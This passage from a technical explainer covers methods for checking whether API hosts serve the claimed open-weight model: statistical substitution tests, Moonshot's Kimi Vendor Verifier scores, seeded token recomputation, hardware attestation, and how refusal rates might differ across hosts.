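The researchers tested 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest based on the hosts' documentation and a short probe. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. If they had not included repetition and presence penalties among the legitimate settings, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time. The table shows how often the test detected a partial replacement with 200 requests.

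| Claimed model and reply length | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, short | Gemma 4 26B | 29% | 89% | 100% |

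An older release of the same model is the hardest to detect, and on the developer's platform it was practically invisible in long replies.

API-TAIL is also a poor test of whether a host has quantized a model, because its legitimate settings include 8-bit and 4-bit weights. When endpoints served 4-bit floating-point weights, it flagged them at most 1.3% of the time on short replies.

| Test | What the tester needs besides the host's text | Requests | False alarms | Power against a quantized copy | Power when 10% of requests are replaced |
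|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality | samples from the reference weights | about 250 | set at 5% or 1% | median 77% for Gao and colleagues (including watermarks), under 20% for Cai and colleagues | 0% |
| Rank-based | a local copy of the weights | one per prompt | set at 5% | higher than model equality at 4 bits, unreliable at 8 | 0% |
| One-word fingerprint | a trusted endpoint | 120 to 600 | 7 to 11% | main trials used other models | main trials used full replacement |
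| Relay audit | a trusted endpoint | 250 | set at 5% | main trials used other models | share estimated in simulations |
| API-TAIL | a local copy of the weights | 200 | up to 6.9% | treats 4-bit weights as legitimate | median 99%, lowest 0% |

The two zeros come from Mei and colleagues, who adapted the older tests and recalibrated them to accept the same range of settings as API-TAIL. Accepting the range of settings an honest host might use makes the tests less powerful than they would be if the tester knew the host's settings.

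### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Developers can also check hosts. After Kimi K2's release, many users sent Moonshot AI feedback about the accuracy of the model's tool calls, and the company found large differences between hosts. It built the 4,000-request test described earlier, which compares each host with Moonshot's own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from November 15, 2025. The F1 score measures how well a host matches the official service on when to call a tool, and the last column gives the share of calls in a valid format.

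| Model and host | F1 score | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking, Fireworks | at least 73% | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Together | at least 73% | 84.6% |
| K2 Thinking, Novita | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 68.1% | 83.1% |
| K2 0905, DeepInfra | at least 80% | 100% |
| K2 0905, Together | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| K2 0905, Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Repeated runs of the official service agreed only 76% of the time for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2 0905, so Moonshot set the acceptable minimums at 73% and 80%. Noise could partly explain Novita's near miss, but not Nebius's result. Nebius called tools about half as often as the official service, and Chutes nearly twice as often. The repaired vLLM setup described earlier had an acceptable score of 83.6%, even though almost a quarter of its calls were invalid.

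Users then reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking. Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, but also found a widespread gap between its own service and other hosts. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents the broader Kimi Vendor Verifier, which the company released with Kimi K2.6. It has six tests:

- **Pre-verification** checks that the host enforces limits on settings such as temperature. A host must pass this before the other tests.
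- **OCRBench** is a five-minute check of image input. The official service scores 91.0.
- **MMMU Pro** checks how the host prepares images for the model. The official score is 78.8.
- **AIME 2025** uses long mathematical answers to expose KV cache bugs and damage from quantization. The official score is 98.4.
- **K2VV ToolCall** is the earlier tool-call test.
- **SWE-Bench** covers complete programming tasks. Moonshot hasn't released its version because it depends on a separate test environment.

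A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, or up to 240 GPU-hours. The black-box tests above need far less computing time, but they don't show which part of the service is faulty. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and it helps engine developers fix the causes.

### Recomputing the host's token choices

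A stronger check is to repeat the host's computation. Sampling looks random, but software generates the randomness from a number called a *seed*. If the tester knows the seed and the sampling procedure, a trusted copy should choose nearly the same tokens. Karvonen and colleagues use this in Token-DiFR. Many engines add seeded noise $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, to each logit $\ell_i$ and pick the highest total. If the host returned token $t$, the tester computes

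$$\delta=\max_i(\ell_i+Tg_i)-(\ell_t+Tg_t)$$

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the trusted copy gives "I" a logit of 5.0 and "Here" a logit of 4.6. The seed adds −0.2 to "I" and 0.5 to "Here", so "Here" scores higher, 5.1 to 4.8. If the host returned "Here", $\delta$ is 0. If it returned "I", $\delta$ is 0.3. Rounding drift could explain an occasional gap of that size, but many such gaps, or a few large ones, suggest a different model or different settings.

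When the setups match, over 98% of tokens agree. The average gap distinguished 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but it took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to distinguish an 8-bit KV cache. The tester can process a whole reply in one pass, which is faster than generating it. The paper estimates the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. The released code works with vLLM but has not been tested with speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one.

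The method requires the weights, so customers can't use it on closed models. Hosts also have to accept a seed and disclose how they sample, unless the tester requests greedy decoding, which needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with about 500,000 tokens per host. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could still pass by running the real model only for greedy requests.

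If the host cooperates further, it can send compressed activations along with its text. A checker can then detect 4-bit weights within two tokens, but the activations don't prove that the text came from normal sampling. A cryptographic proof would give the strongest guarantee, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes per token for Llama 2 7B.

### Hardware attestation

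*Hardware attestation* verifies a hosted model through the processor rather than the model's output. The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, which isolates a program from the machine's owner. The hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with a published value. If the hash covers the weights, chat template and engine settings, the host can't change them unnoticed.

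Google Cloud already offers machines with H100 GPUs suitable for confidential inference, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Chrapek and Copik's *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss in throughput on the H100, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200, with high overhead for small jobs, and finds that its attestation layer added no further overhead.

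*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Confidential.ai, 2026) reports that confidential computing reduces the B200's performance by about 1 to 3% with careful configuration and 30 to 40% with standard inference software. Confidential.ai is a vendor in this field, so it has an interest in the lower figure. Performance loss is therefore no longer a strong objection for large, busy services, but the host still has to adopt the hardware and publish the expected measurement.

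### Refusals after a pass

The output tests use mostly harmless prompts. Gao and colleagues used Wikipedia passages, programming tasks and general instructions. Bruckner left refusals out of the fingerprint so that changes to a host's safety layer wouldn't affect it. None of the Kimi Vendor Verifier's six tests measures refusal, so a host could match every official score and still answer harmful requests that Moonshot's service refuses.

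Such a gap is plausible because, in Kaya's experiments, 4-bit rounding made one small model more compliant and another less, and API-TAIL would accept 4-bit weights as an honest choice in both cases. Conversely, a mismatch with an innocent cause can matter for safety. An outdated chat template, for example, can weaken refusals.

Recomputation and attestation support a firmer conclusion. If the weights, template and settings match those of the original model, the original's refusal results should largely carry over, apart from differences caused by the inference engine. But the host may also run a separate filter that blocks requests or replies, in which case customers would see a different refusal rate from the same model.

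Testers could also run model equality testing on harmful prompts, since Gao and colleagues designed it for whatever prompts a user cares about. The 50-token replies they used would include the opening words, which usually determine whether the reply is a refusal. But a hosted copy could fail the test just by wording its refusals differently, and the test could miss a small drop in refusals. To measure how often the hosted model refuses, testers have to send it the harmful prompts, label each reply as a refusal or not, and compare the results with the original model's.
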